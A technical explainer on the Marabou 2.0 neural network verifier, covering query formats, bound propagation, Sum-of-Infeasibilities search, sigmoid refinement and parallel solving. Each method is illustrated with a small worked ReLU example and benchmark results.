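# Marabou 2.0 and its algorithms for verifying neural networks

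## Stating the query and tightening neuron bounds

Marabou 2.0 is an open-source program for verifying neural networks. The user supplies a trained network, a range of inputs and a description of outputs that should never occur. The program then either finds an input in the range that produces such an output or proves that no such input exists. Testing can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists, because a range of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs and each test checks only one. Researchers have run Marabou on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, image classifiers, robot controllers and a scheduler for computing clusters.

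### The question and its two answers

Each neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z). A ReLU is in its active phase when z is at least 0, where it returns z, and in its inactive phase when z is below 0, where it returns 0. Apart from the phases, everything in a ReLU network is linear.

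Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, define a verification query as a network, an input region and an output region that represents unsafe behaviour. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if some input in the first region produces an output in the second, and it comes with such an input as a counterexample. If no such input exists, the answer is UNSAT, which proves the safety property.

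*Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) introduces the tool with the standard example of local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a correctly labeled image if changing each pixel by at most a small number ε never changes the label. The query asks for a counterexample, in which every pixel lies within ε of its original value and some other class scores at least as high as the correct one. With ten classes, the forbidden region is a union of nine pieces, one for each incorrect class. An UNSAT answer establishes robustness for that image and ε, but not for any other image.

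A complete verifier always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time, but it can take a long time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every query. Fixing the phase of every ReLU would reduce the query to a linear program (LP), which optimises a linear function under linear constraints and is easy to solve. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each.

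Practical verifiers avoid most of those combinations by pairing convex relaxation with branch and bound. A convex relaxation is a looser version of the query that is easy to solve and contains every true solution and some false ones. If the relaxation has no solution, the answer is UNSAT. If it is too loose to decide, branch and bound makes a case split, which divides the query in two by fixing one ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other, and then bounds each half again. The whole query is UNSAT only if every piece is UNSAT.

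Marabou descends from that 2017 program. *Reluplex*, by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, all at Stanford University, extended simplex, the classic method for LPs, so that it could also repair violated ReLUs. The first Marabou, in 2019, was a rewrite from scratch with its own simplex engine and limited reasoning about the network as a whole. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference, described the second version. Seven of its seventeen authors worked at Stanford and six, including Katz, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The others were at Heriot-Watt, Strathclyde and East China Normal universities.

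### A network small enough to work by hand

Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂),

y = h₁ + h₂.

Query A asks whether y can reach 2.5. Query B asks whether y can reach 1.5.

Two ReLUs have only four combinations of phases to check. If both are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y equals that neuron's z, which is also at most 2. If both are inactive, y is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, so query A is UNSAT and query B is SAT. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample for B, with output 2.

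### Writing the query down

The usual way to give Marabou a query is with two files. One holds the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. The other holds the property in VNN-LIB, a small text language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, query A looks like this, with each operator written before its arguments:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
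(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

The last line confuses newcomers because it asserts the violation, which the user hopes is impossible. The field's annual contest follows the same convention. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

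Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that version 1.0 never had a formal syntax, so tools developed incompatible dialects, and that it allows only one network with one input and one output. It also leaves number types unstated. A deployed network rounds at every floating-point step, while many verifiers treat it as an exact function of real numbers. In version 2.0, a query can declare its variables as "real", which explicitly allows this exact treatment, though rounding may undermine the result. The competition plans to move fully to 2.0 next year. The VNN-LIB parser in the 2024 Marabou paper predates version 2.0.

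The second way to give Marabou a query is through Python. The user loads an ONNX file with one call, sets bounds on input and output variables, adds any further linear constraints and calls the solver. Marabou's Python reference describes the return value as a dictionary of values for the variables if the query is SAT and an empty dictionary if it is UNSAT. (The online documentation has fallen behind the code, according to Isac's tutorial.) The user can also skip the network file, start from an empty query, number the variables, and add each equation and each ReLU by hand. This takes more work but allows queries that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express. For instance, a query can constrain a hidden neuron by setting the lower bound of a ReLU's input to 0 so that the ReLU must be active. A query can also chain several copies of one network, which is how researchers searched for infinite loops in a robot's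 navigation policy.

### From the query to the solver

However the query is entered, Marabou stores it as a set of variables with bounds, linear equations and inequalities, and non-linear constraints such as ReLUs. The Preprocessor first passes over all the constraints repeatedly, using each one to tighten the bounds of its variables. When the bounds on a ReLU's input determine its phase (active or inactive), the Preprocessor replaces the ReLU with a linear equation. It also merges equal variables and removes constants, keeping a map to the original numbering so that the user can interpret a counterexample. Another pass adds auxiliary variables that reduce the computation needed for later case splits. Marabou 1.0 also propagated bounds this way, but slowly enough to delay whole runs. Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made the pass about 60 times faster.

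The Network-level Reasoner represents the network as connected layers and computes bounds that depend on this structure. It works with the SMT Solver, a module named after satisfiability modulo theories, the branch of automated reasoning it comes from. The SMT Solver makes the case splits and, at each state of the search, runs a procedure named DeepSoI that looks for a true solution.

Marabou can optionally use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, in three ways. Gurobi can solve the LPs in some of the bound analyses, and it can replace Marabou's own simplex engine in DeepSoI. In a separate mode, Marabou preprocesses the query and tightens its bounds, then passes the whole query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Marabou's README recommends building with Gurobi for the best speed.

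The modules do not all handle the same functions, and this decides whether a given query can count on a definite answer:

| Constraint | Preprocessor, Reasoner and Gurobi interface | Case-splitting solver | Refinement module (CEGAR) | Proof production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign, max, disjunctions of linear constraints | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Round, clip | Yes | Yes | No | No |
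| Sigmoid, tanh | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Softmax, products of two variables | Yes | No | No | No |

Functions in the first two rows are piecewise linear, so case splits can reduce them to linear constraints. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so Marabou encloses them in a relaxation, which a separate module can refine step by step where a false solution appears. Softmax and products get a relaxation without this refinement, and the Gurobi interface also encodes every curved function only as a relaxation. On networks with curved functions, Marabou can therefore fail to reach an answer even with unlimited time. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applied Marabou to an easier case, two small anomaly classifiers for a space application. With one layer of ten ReLUs, every query ended in a definite answer.

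### Triangles and lines

Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron by passing bounds through the layers. The simplest form uses intervals. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4, twice the true maximum. The bound is loose because this method treats the two neurons as independent. In fact, z₁ and z₂ cannot both equal 2, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

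A better method keeps track of how h depends on z. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. Over that range the graph of the ReLU is a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex shape around it is the triangle with those three corners, and the triangle's edges give three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

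The third constraint keeps h on or below the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so this constraint is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Researchers call the three constraints together the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after the solver in which Rüdiger Ehlers used it in 2017.

An LP solver can work with the triangles directly, at the price of one LP for every limit it computes. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, avoids the LPs by keeping only one of the two lower edges. CROWN, from Huan Zhang and colleagues at about the same time, uses the same kind of bound, and so Marabou's developers write DeepPoly/CROWN. With one line above each ReLU and one below, bounding a neuron becomes plain substitution. To find an upper limit for y:

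1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Replace each z by its own weighted sum of the layer before, and repeat until only inputs remain.
4. Put in the input values that make the expression largest.

Keeping both lower edges would leave a choice at every neuron, and the number of expressions to try would multiply from layer to layer.

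In the example both weights are positive, so

y ≤ (0.5z₁ + 1) + (0.5z₂ + 1) = 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which captures the dependence that interval bounds lose. The upper bound of 3 is still above 2.5, so query A stays open. An LP solver with the full triangles would do no better, because at the input (1, 0) both z values are 1 and the triangles allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, which gives y = 3, although the real network returns 2 there. Query B also stays open, because proving SAT requires an actual input and an upper bound above 1.5 doesn't provide one.

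Any lower line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. DeepPoly takes α = 1 when u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower and upper lines. Here the two areas are equal, but the resulting bounds differ. Taking α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁ and hence only y ≥ −2. The competing tool α,β-CROWN optimises these slopes.

### Seven analyses and a default

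Marabou 2.0 contains seven bound analyses, listed here roughly from cheap and loose to expensive and tight:

| Analysis | Method | External LP solver |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Passes a lowest and highest value through the layers | No |
| Symbolic bound propagation | Passes linear expressions in the inputs through the layers | No |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | Encloses each ReLU between two lines and substitutes back to the inputs | No |
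| LP-based tightening | Minimises and maximises each neuron over the relaxation | Yes |
| Forward-backward analysis | Alternates passes from the inputs and from the forbidden outputs | Yes |
| MILP-based tightening | Optimises each neuron with the ReLUs encoded exactly | Yes |
| Iterative propagation | Tests the phases of individual ReLUs and fixes a ReLU when one phase is impossible | Yes |

DeepPoly/CROWN is the default. It needs no commercial software and is fast enough to run again at every new search state. Rerunning it helps because each case split changes the bounds. Suppose we split query A on the first ReLU. In the inactive half, h₁ = 0, so y ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1 ≤ 2, which rules out that half. In the active half, h₁ = z₁ exactly, but the analysis gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3. A second split, on the other ReLU, makes everything linear and rules out both remaining pieces.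 The search checks three pieces instead of four because the new bounds ruled out one branch before it was split again. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, ruling out a branch early can remove an enormous subtree.

Shmuel and Katz tested inside Marabou whether tighter bounds justify the extra computation. Their method, partial multi-neuron relaxation, adds constraints that tie several neurons together, which the triangles cannot do. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would be such a constraint, and it would settle query A at once. They applied the extra constraints to only two or three selected neurons at a time, and only in the first round of bounding. They used DeepPoly for every later state because repeating the new method throughout would have taken too much computation. On 344 local robustness queries about small classifiers of handwritten digits, this version solved 301 within the time limit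 of almost four hours per query, against 202 for Marabou with DeepPoly alone. A third version, which tied together nearly all the neurons, solved only 94. On many easy queries, plain DeepPoly was the fastest of the three. The default therefore leaves room for improvement at the start of a run, but the third version's result is a good argument against simply using the tightest bounds available.

### Working backwards from the output

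The limits so far were computed forward from the inputs, without using the forbidden region. Including that region can help a lot. In query A, y must be at least 2.5 and neither h can exceed 2, so each h must be at least 0.5. Both ReLUs are then active, so y equals 2x₁, which cannot exceed 2. The query is therefore UNSAT, and no case split is needed. Marabou's Preprocessor makes this kind of deduction because it propagates bounds over all constraints, including the one on y. A verifier that used only the forward limits of 4 and 3 would have to search. The same step doesn't help with query B, because y ≥ 1.5 still allows either h to be 0.

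Forward-backward analysis applies this reasoning to deep networks, using LPs instead of simple arithmetic. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, illustrate it on a small network with Leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of zeroing them. DeepPoly alone could not prove the property. Solving LPs backward from the forbidden outputs showed that a violation would require one neuron in the first hidden layer to lie between −7.5 and −1.5, but the forward pass had already bounded that neuron between −0.1 and 1. The ranges do not overlap, so no violation exists. The general method solves two LPs per neuron, and the LPs for neurons in the same layer can be solved in parallel.

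### Recovering the network from bare constraints

Layer-by-layer analyses require the network's layer structure, but a query built by hand in Python contains only equations and ReLUs. Marabou reconstructs the network from these, starting with the input variables and adding variables that it can compute from those already placed. In the example, the equations for z₁ and z₂ form the first layer, the two ReLUs form the next, and the equation for y completes the network. The result is a graph of layers with their weights and sources. If the reconstruction fails, Marabou continues without network-level bounds.

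This was useful for Decima, a scheduler that uses a graph neural network to decide which job a computing cluster should run next. The network passes messages along the graph of tasks within each job. The computation is more than 100 layers deep when written out as ordinary layers, whereas verifiers at the time mostly handled fewer than 20. It is also awkward to express in ONNX. The researchers therefore encoded Decima through the Python interface as linear and non-linear constraints, and the Reasoner recovered a layered network from them, including the residual connections that skip over layers.

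They checked strategy-proofness, meaning that a user cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating what it needs. At that depth, forward bounds alone become very loose, which is why forward-backward analysis was developed. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined and failed for some, with counterexamples showing how. These results are local, like those for robustness. Each proof covers one job profile and a stated range of misreporting, so none establishes that Decima is strategy-proof in general.

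## Searching for a counterexample with Sum-of-Infeasibilities

If the bounds don't settle a query, Marabou searches for a counterexample. An LP solver can quickly find values that satisfy the linear constraints and the triangle relaxation, but those values may violate some ReLUs. Reluplex, the 2017 procedure, repaired violated ReLUs one at a time. It changed h or z so that h equalled max(0, z), then used simplex steps to correct any bounds this broke. After five repairs to the same ReLU, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it made a case split on that ReLU.

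These repairs can undo each other. Query A, for example, asks whether y can reach 2.5. With only the forward bounds of −2 and 2 on z₁ and z₂, the relaxation allows x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.25. (This example leaves out the step in which Marabou's Preprocessor works backwards from the output, which would settle the query before any search.) Both z₁ and z₂ are 1, so these values violate both ReLUs. Lowering h₁ to 1 repairs the first ReLU but reduces y to 2.25. Simplex can restore y to 2.5 by raising h₁ back to 1.25, but this violates the first ReLU again.

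*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) points out that only a case split can break such a cycle. Its procedure, DeepSoI, adds up all the violations in one cost function and uses the LP solver to reduce it. According to the 2024 system description by Wu and colleagues, DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in practice and has replaced it as Marabou's default.

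### A cost that is zero only at true solutions

For a ReLU with input z and output h, the error is

E = min(h − z, h).

The term h − z is the error if the ReLU is active, since h should then equal z, and h is the error if it is inactive, since h should then be 0. The Sum-of-Infeasibilities (SoI) adds up E over all the ReLUs that the bounds have not fixed. In the solution above, each ReLU has an error of min(0.25, 1.25) = 0.25, so the SoI is 0.5.

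Within the relaxation, the SoI is zero exactly at the true solutions. The triangle requires h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, so no E can be negative, and the sum is zero only if every E is zero. Each ReLU then has either h = z or h = 0. If h = z, then z ≥ 0 because h ≥ 0. If h = 0, then z ≤ 0 because h ≥ z. In both cases h = max(0, z), so every ReLU holds. The relaxation already contains all the linear constraints, so the values form a true solution. Conversely, at a true solution every h equals either z or 0, so every E is zero.

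PeregriNN, an earlier verifier, also guided its LP solver with an objective. Unlike the SoI, which is exact, that objective only approximates the violation, so reaching its minimum does not guarantee a real counterexample.

An LP solver cannot minimise the SoI directly, because each ReLU contributes the smaller of two linear functions, which is concave. Descending a concave function can end at a local minimum that is not the global one. A phase pattern picks one term for each ReLU, h − z for active or h for inactive, and the sum of the chosen terms is linear. At any point, the SoI equals the smallest of these sums over all phase patterns. Minimising the sum for each pattern separately and keeping the lowest result therefore gives the minimum of the SoI.

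The example has four patterns:

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Cost | Minimum in query A (y ≥ 2.5) | Minimum in query B (y ≥ 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | y − 2x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | y − z₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | y − z₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | y | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In query A, y is at least 2.5 while 2x₁, z₁ and z₂ are each at most 2, so the SoI is at least 0.5 for every pattern. Because it never reaches zero, the query is UNSAT. Checking every pattern like this works only on toy networks.

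### The random walk

DeepSoI samples the patterns instead of listing them:

1. Solve the relaxation. If it has no solution, return UNSAT. If the solution satisfies every ReLU, return SAT.
2. Take the initial phase pattern from the signs of the z values in that solution.
3. Minimise the pattern's cost with the LP solver. If the minimum is zero, return SAT.
4. Pick one ReLU at random, flip its phase in the pattern and minimise the new cost. If that minimum is zero, return SAT.
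5. Accept the new pattern with probability min(1, exp(−β × cost increase)). Otherwise, keep the old pattern and count a rejection.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5. After T rejections, give up and leave the query to a case split.

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a large set so that low-cost members turn up more often. It always accepts a flip that doesn't raise the cost and sometimes accepts one that does, which lets the walk leave a local minimum. With β = 10, the value in the 2022 tests, the walk accepts a cost increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Successive LPs differ only in the objective, so the solver can continue from its last solution.

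For query B, suppose the LP solver first returns x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.75. This gives y = 1.5, although the network's real output at that input is 0. Both z values are negative, so the walk starts from the all-inactive pattern, whose minimum cost is 1.5. Flipping ReLU 1 changes the cost to y − z₁, which the LP solver can bring down to 0 at the input (1, 1). There h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, both ReLU constraints hold, and the real output is 2, so DeepSoI has found a counterexample after one flip. Flipping ReLU 2 instead would have given a counterexample at (1, −1).

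Query A has no solution, so the walk can never reach a cost of zero. Suppose it starts with both ReLUs active, at cost 0.5. Flipping ReLU 2 leaves the cost at 0.5, so DeepSoI accepts the flip. Flipping ReLU 1 as well would raise the cost to 2.5, and DeepSoI accepts that flip with a probability of about two in a billion. If T is 2 and DeepSoI randomly picks ReLU 1 twice in a row, it stops without an answer.

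If a counterexample exists, the probability that the walk finds it approaches 1 as the walk continues, because there are finitely many patterns and single flips can connect any two of them. But Wu, Zeljić and colleagues give no convergence rate, and proving UNSAT this way would require visiting every pattern. The limiting guarantee also has little bearing on an actual run, which stops after a few rejections. Marabou's completeness on ReLU networks comes from the case splits around DeepSoI.

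### Choosing the next split

Drawn as a tree, the case splits that settle query A with DeepPoly's bounds look like this:

```
Query A: can y reach 2.5?
|
+-- ReLU 1 inactive: y is at most 2          UNSAT
|
+-- ReLU 1 active: y is at most 3            still open
    |
    +-- ReLU 2 inactive: y = z1, at most 2   UNSAT
    |
    +-- ReLU 2 active: y = 2*x1, at most 2   UNSAT
```

At the open node, DeepSoI could also have ruled out a counterexample without a second split. Only ReLU 2 is unfixed there, so the cost has two patterns, and both have a minimum of 0.5. With dozens of unfixed ReLUs, it would have to split.

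Marabou 2.0 makes each of these splits by changing one bound. It stores h − z as an auxiliary variable that is never negative. Setting that variable's upper bound to 0 makes the ReLU active, and setting the upper bound of h to 0 makes the ReLU inactive. Because a split adds no equation, simplex does not have to rebuild its table of equations. In the developers' measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

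The order of splits has a large effect on the size of the tree. Marabou chooses the ReLU that seems to affect the SoI most, since fixing it should bring DeepSoI closer either to a solution or to a proof that none exists. Measuring the effect of every ReLU exactly would be expensive, but the random walk supplies estimates at no extra cost. Each time the walk proposes flipping a ReLU, Marabou records the absolute change in cost, Δ, and updates that ReLU's pseudo-impact (PI):

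PI ← γ × PI + (1 − γ) × Δ.

PI starts at 0. The weight γ, 0.5 in the tests, gives older observations less influence because they came from patterns that the walk has since left. In the walk on query A, the flip of ReLU 2 had Δ = 0 and left its PI at 0. The two proposals to flip ReLU 1 each had Δ = 2, which raised its PI to 1 and then to 1.5, so the heuristic would split on ReLU 1.

Marabou has few observations to go on near the root, so it uses a static order there, for example at depths below three. This is a weakness because a bad split near the root can double the work of everything below it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes pseudo-impact as the state-of-the-art heuristic in Marabou, but its own method spends much more computation on the first splits. The version for Marabou takes ten candidate ReLUs, simulates splitting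 on each and then on one more, and counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If a split fixes *a* ReLUs in one half and *b* in the other, it scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so five and five (2.3) beats nine and one (0.8). In the best case across Marabou and α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 57% more instances.

Pseudo-impact uses only what the search has already computed. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) call such methods reactive and instead simulate splits to learn which phases force others.

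Other researchers have searched for counterexamples by changing the order in which the verifier visits open subproblems. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to favour the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) argues that a fixed policy has no remedy when its heuristic works badly, whereas a randomised search can try again with another seed. DeepSoI is also randomised, and Marabou can run it with several seeds in parallel.

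### What the 2022 tests found

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues tested a prototype on 990 robustness queries, 90 for each of 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or German traffic signs, or estimated an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway. Each run was limited to one processor thread, 8 GB of memory and one hour. Gurobi solved the LPs.

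| Configuration | Queries solved (of 990) |
|---|---|
| LP relaxation and case splits, without SoI | 463 |
| Exact MILP encoding | 673 |
| DeepSoI with an older branching heuristic | 711 |
| Greedy local search on the SoI, with pseudo-impact | 721 |
| DeepSoI with pseudo-impact | 730 |
| ERAN with DeepPoly | 663 |
| ERAN with a tighter multi-neuron relaxation | 645 |

The configurations that solved 463 and 711 queries used the same initial bounds and the same branching heuristic, so the SoI accounts for the 248-query difference. Pseudo-impact added only 19 more, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule solved 9 more than a simpler greedy search. Running DeepSoI with both branching heuristics in parallel solved 742, so neither heuristic was best on every query.

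DeepSoI's advantage over MILP was also uneven. With pseudo-impact, DeepSoI solved 71 queries on one taxiway network, compared with MILP's 40, and 51 on the deepest photograph classifier, compared with MILP's 30. On the smallest digit network, MILP solved 77 and DeepSoI solved 70. PeregriNN could read only the three digit networks, where it solved 121 of 270 queries and DeepSoI solved 136.

ERAN, a strong CPU verifier at the time, solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds. DeepSoI spends longer at each search state, which wastes time on easy queries that a few quick splits would settle. In a two-thread comparison, DeepSoI's gains over ERAN were mainly on SAT queries, as expected from a method that looks for solutions. The researchers left out GPU tools such as α,β-CROWN because the prototype ran on CPUs, so the tests do not show how DeepSoI ranked among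 all the verifiers of 2022.

Performance depended most on T, the number of rejections allowed. A separate experiment varied T from 1 to 6 on 360 queries, with Marabou's own simplex engine and a fixed order of splits:

| T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average seconds, shared UNSAT queries | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
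| Average search states, same queries | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

Marabou generally found more counterexamples with a larger T. On UNSAT queries, raising T from 1 to 3 also more than halved the number of search states, which is more surprising because a longer walk cannot find a solution that does not exist. The likely reason is that simplex derives new bounds while it minimises each cost function, and Marabou keeps them. By T = 6, solving the extra LPs took more time than the smaller tree saved. The main tests used T = 2, which the researchers had tuned on some of the digit queries with Gurobi as the solver, so another value may work better elsewhere.

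Adversarial attacks are fast algorithms built only to find counterexamples. To test whether DeepSoI adds anything to them, the researchers ran AutoAttack, a leading attack algorithm, on 40 images for each of the three digit networks. They then used DeepSoI to look for a successful attack with a smaller perturbation, lowering the limit by 2% at a time until DeepSoI proved UNSAT or ran for 30 minutes. It found a smaller perturbation in 53.3% of the 120 cases, with an average reduction of 26.3% and a maximum of 58%. For these networks, relying on AutoAttack alone would often have overestimated their robustness.

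### Refining sigmoid and tanh

DeepSoI needs piecewise-linear functions, because each phase must give a linear cost. For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou's refinement module runs a loop around the solver called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Wu, Tagomori and colleagues developed in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). It first encloses each curve between two straight lines and solves the resulting query. If that query is UNSAT, so is the original. If the solver returns a solution, Marabou checks it against the real curves. A solution that fits them is a real counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou tightens the enclosure just enough to exclude that solution and solves again.

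For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) rises from 0.5 to 0.982 as its input v goes from 0 to 4, and the lower line joins the two ends of this curve. At v = 2, the line is at 0.741 and the curve is at 0.881, so a false solution could give the neuron an output of 0.741. Marabou replaces the lower line with two segments that start at the ends of the curve and meet on it at (2, 0.881). This new bound excludes the false solution but keeps every point on the curve. Because the bound bends at v = 2, the solver can treat it like a ReLU and split the problem into v ≤ 2 and v > 2.

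Wu, Tagomori and colleagues proved that two segments suffice to exclude any false solution without cutting off any part of the curve, so every UNSAT answer is sound. They did not prove that the loop ends, since the next false solution can lie close to the previous one. Each new bound can also add a case split, so they allowed at most 30 in the first round and doubled the limit in each later round.

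The method is designed to verify classifiers against changes such as fog or shearing, which are hard to describe with equations. A second neural network, trained to generate the altered images, replaces the equations, and its last layer has 784 or 3,072 sigmoids. For the first pair of digit networks, refinement raised the average size of the change that Marabou could certify from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. Refinement gave the best average size for all ten pairs of networks. Using two or three segments for every sigmoid from the start did worse, at 0.137, which supports adding segments only where a false solution appears.

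The gains were larger on ordinary robustness queries for four sigmoid classifiers. Refinement starting from PRIMA, a tighter relaxation than DeepPoly, raised the number of proofs from 230 to 299. α,β-CROWN had already solved 29 of the 35 sigmoid queries from the field's 2021 competition, and refinement solved one more.

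## Dividing the work among processors and reusing earlier results

A case split produces two independent subproblems, so two processors can solve them at the same time. In Marabou 2.0's split-and-conquer mode, each processor works on a different part of the query. In portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed. Marabou also saves time by reusing intermediate results within a search, and researchers have since extended this to series of related queries.

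### Split-and-conquer

It is hard to divide a query evenly in advance, because the difficulty of each part only becomes clear once a solver has tried it. Split-and-conquer uses time limits to find the hard parts. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe it with four parameters:

- N₀, the number of subqueries at the start
- T₀, the time limit for each of them
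- N, the number of pieces into which Marabou divides a subquery that times out
- F, the factor by which the time limit grows after each division

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the query into N₀ subqueries and put them in a queue, each with time limit T₀.
2. Whenever a processor is idle, give it the next subquery.
3. If the subquery is SAT, stop and return SAT for the whole query.
4. If it is UNSAT, discard it.
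5. If it times out, divide it into N pieces and put them in the queue with a time limit F times as long.
6. When no subqueries remain, return UNSAT.

If F is above 1, the time limits eventually become long enough for the solver to finish, so the process ends. The 2020 tests used N₀ equal to the number of processors, T₀ in seconds equal to a tenth of the network's size, N = 4 and F = 1.5.

A call that times out produces no answer, but on UNSAT queries such calls make up less than 1/N of the total. To see why, let t be the number of calls that time out. The queue receives N₀ subqueries at the start and N more after each timeout. The solver must process all of them before returning UNSAT, so it makes N₀ + Nt calls. The fraction that time out is

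t/(N₀ + Nt) < 1/N.

With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out. These calls can take up a much larger share of the running time, because each one uses its whole time limit. The bound does not apply to SAT queries, where the search stops with subqueries still in the queue.

As an example, take Query A, which asks whether y can reach 2.5, with N₀ = 1, N = 2, and each split halving the range of x₁. For simplicity, suppose each call only computes DeepPoly's forward bounds and counts as timed out if those bounds don't settle its query.

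| Range of x₁ | Range of z₁ and z₂ | Upper line for each h | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.5z + 1 | 3 | Unsettled |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | (z + 2)/3 | 4/3 | UNSAT |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2(z + 1)/3 | 8/3 | Unsettled |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 0.6(z + 1) | 1.8 | UNSAT |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.8(z + 0.5) | 2.4 | UNSAT |

Three of the five calls prove UNSAT and two remain unsettled, which is below the limit of one half. Although no call fixes a ReLU directly, the bounds improve because narrower inputs narrow the ranges of z₁ and z₂, which makes the triangles smaller.

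The choice of which input to divide matters even in this example. When x₁ runs from 0 to 1, x₂ still runs from −1 to 1, so a simple rule that divides the widest range would choose x₂. Both halves would then have an upper bound of exactly 2.5, and neither would be settled.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Input splitting works well when a network has only a few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five, so halving the range of one input can fix many ReLUs. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of one pixel changes almost nothing. For networks that take images as input, Marabou can instead divide the query with case splits on ReLUs.

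A good split produces parts that are easier to solve than the original query and about as hard as each other. Suppose one split gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. Both add up to 310 seconds, but two processors finish the first pair in 300 seconds and the second in 160. Some splits are even worse and leave a part that takes as long as the original query.

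Solving the parts just to compare them would defeat the purpose, so Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues estimate the balance from the bounds. If a ReLU's input lies between a and b, with a below 0 and b above 0, its polarity is

p = (a + b)/(b − a).

Polarity lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 when the range is symmetric around zero. In query A, both ReLUs start with the range −2 to 2 and polarity 0. A ReLU with the range −10 to 1 has polarity −0.82. Its active part covers only the range from 0 to 1, so that part will probably be much easier to solve than the other. Marabou takes the first 5% of unfixed ReLUs, counting from the input side, and splits on the one with polarity closest to 0. It chooses from early layers because fixing a ReLU there tightens the bounds of more neurons.

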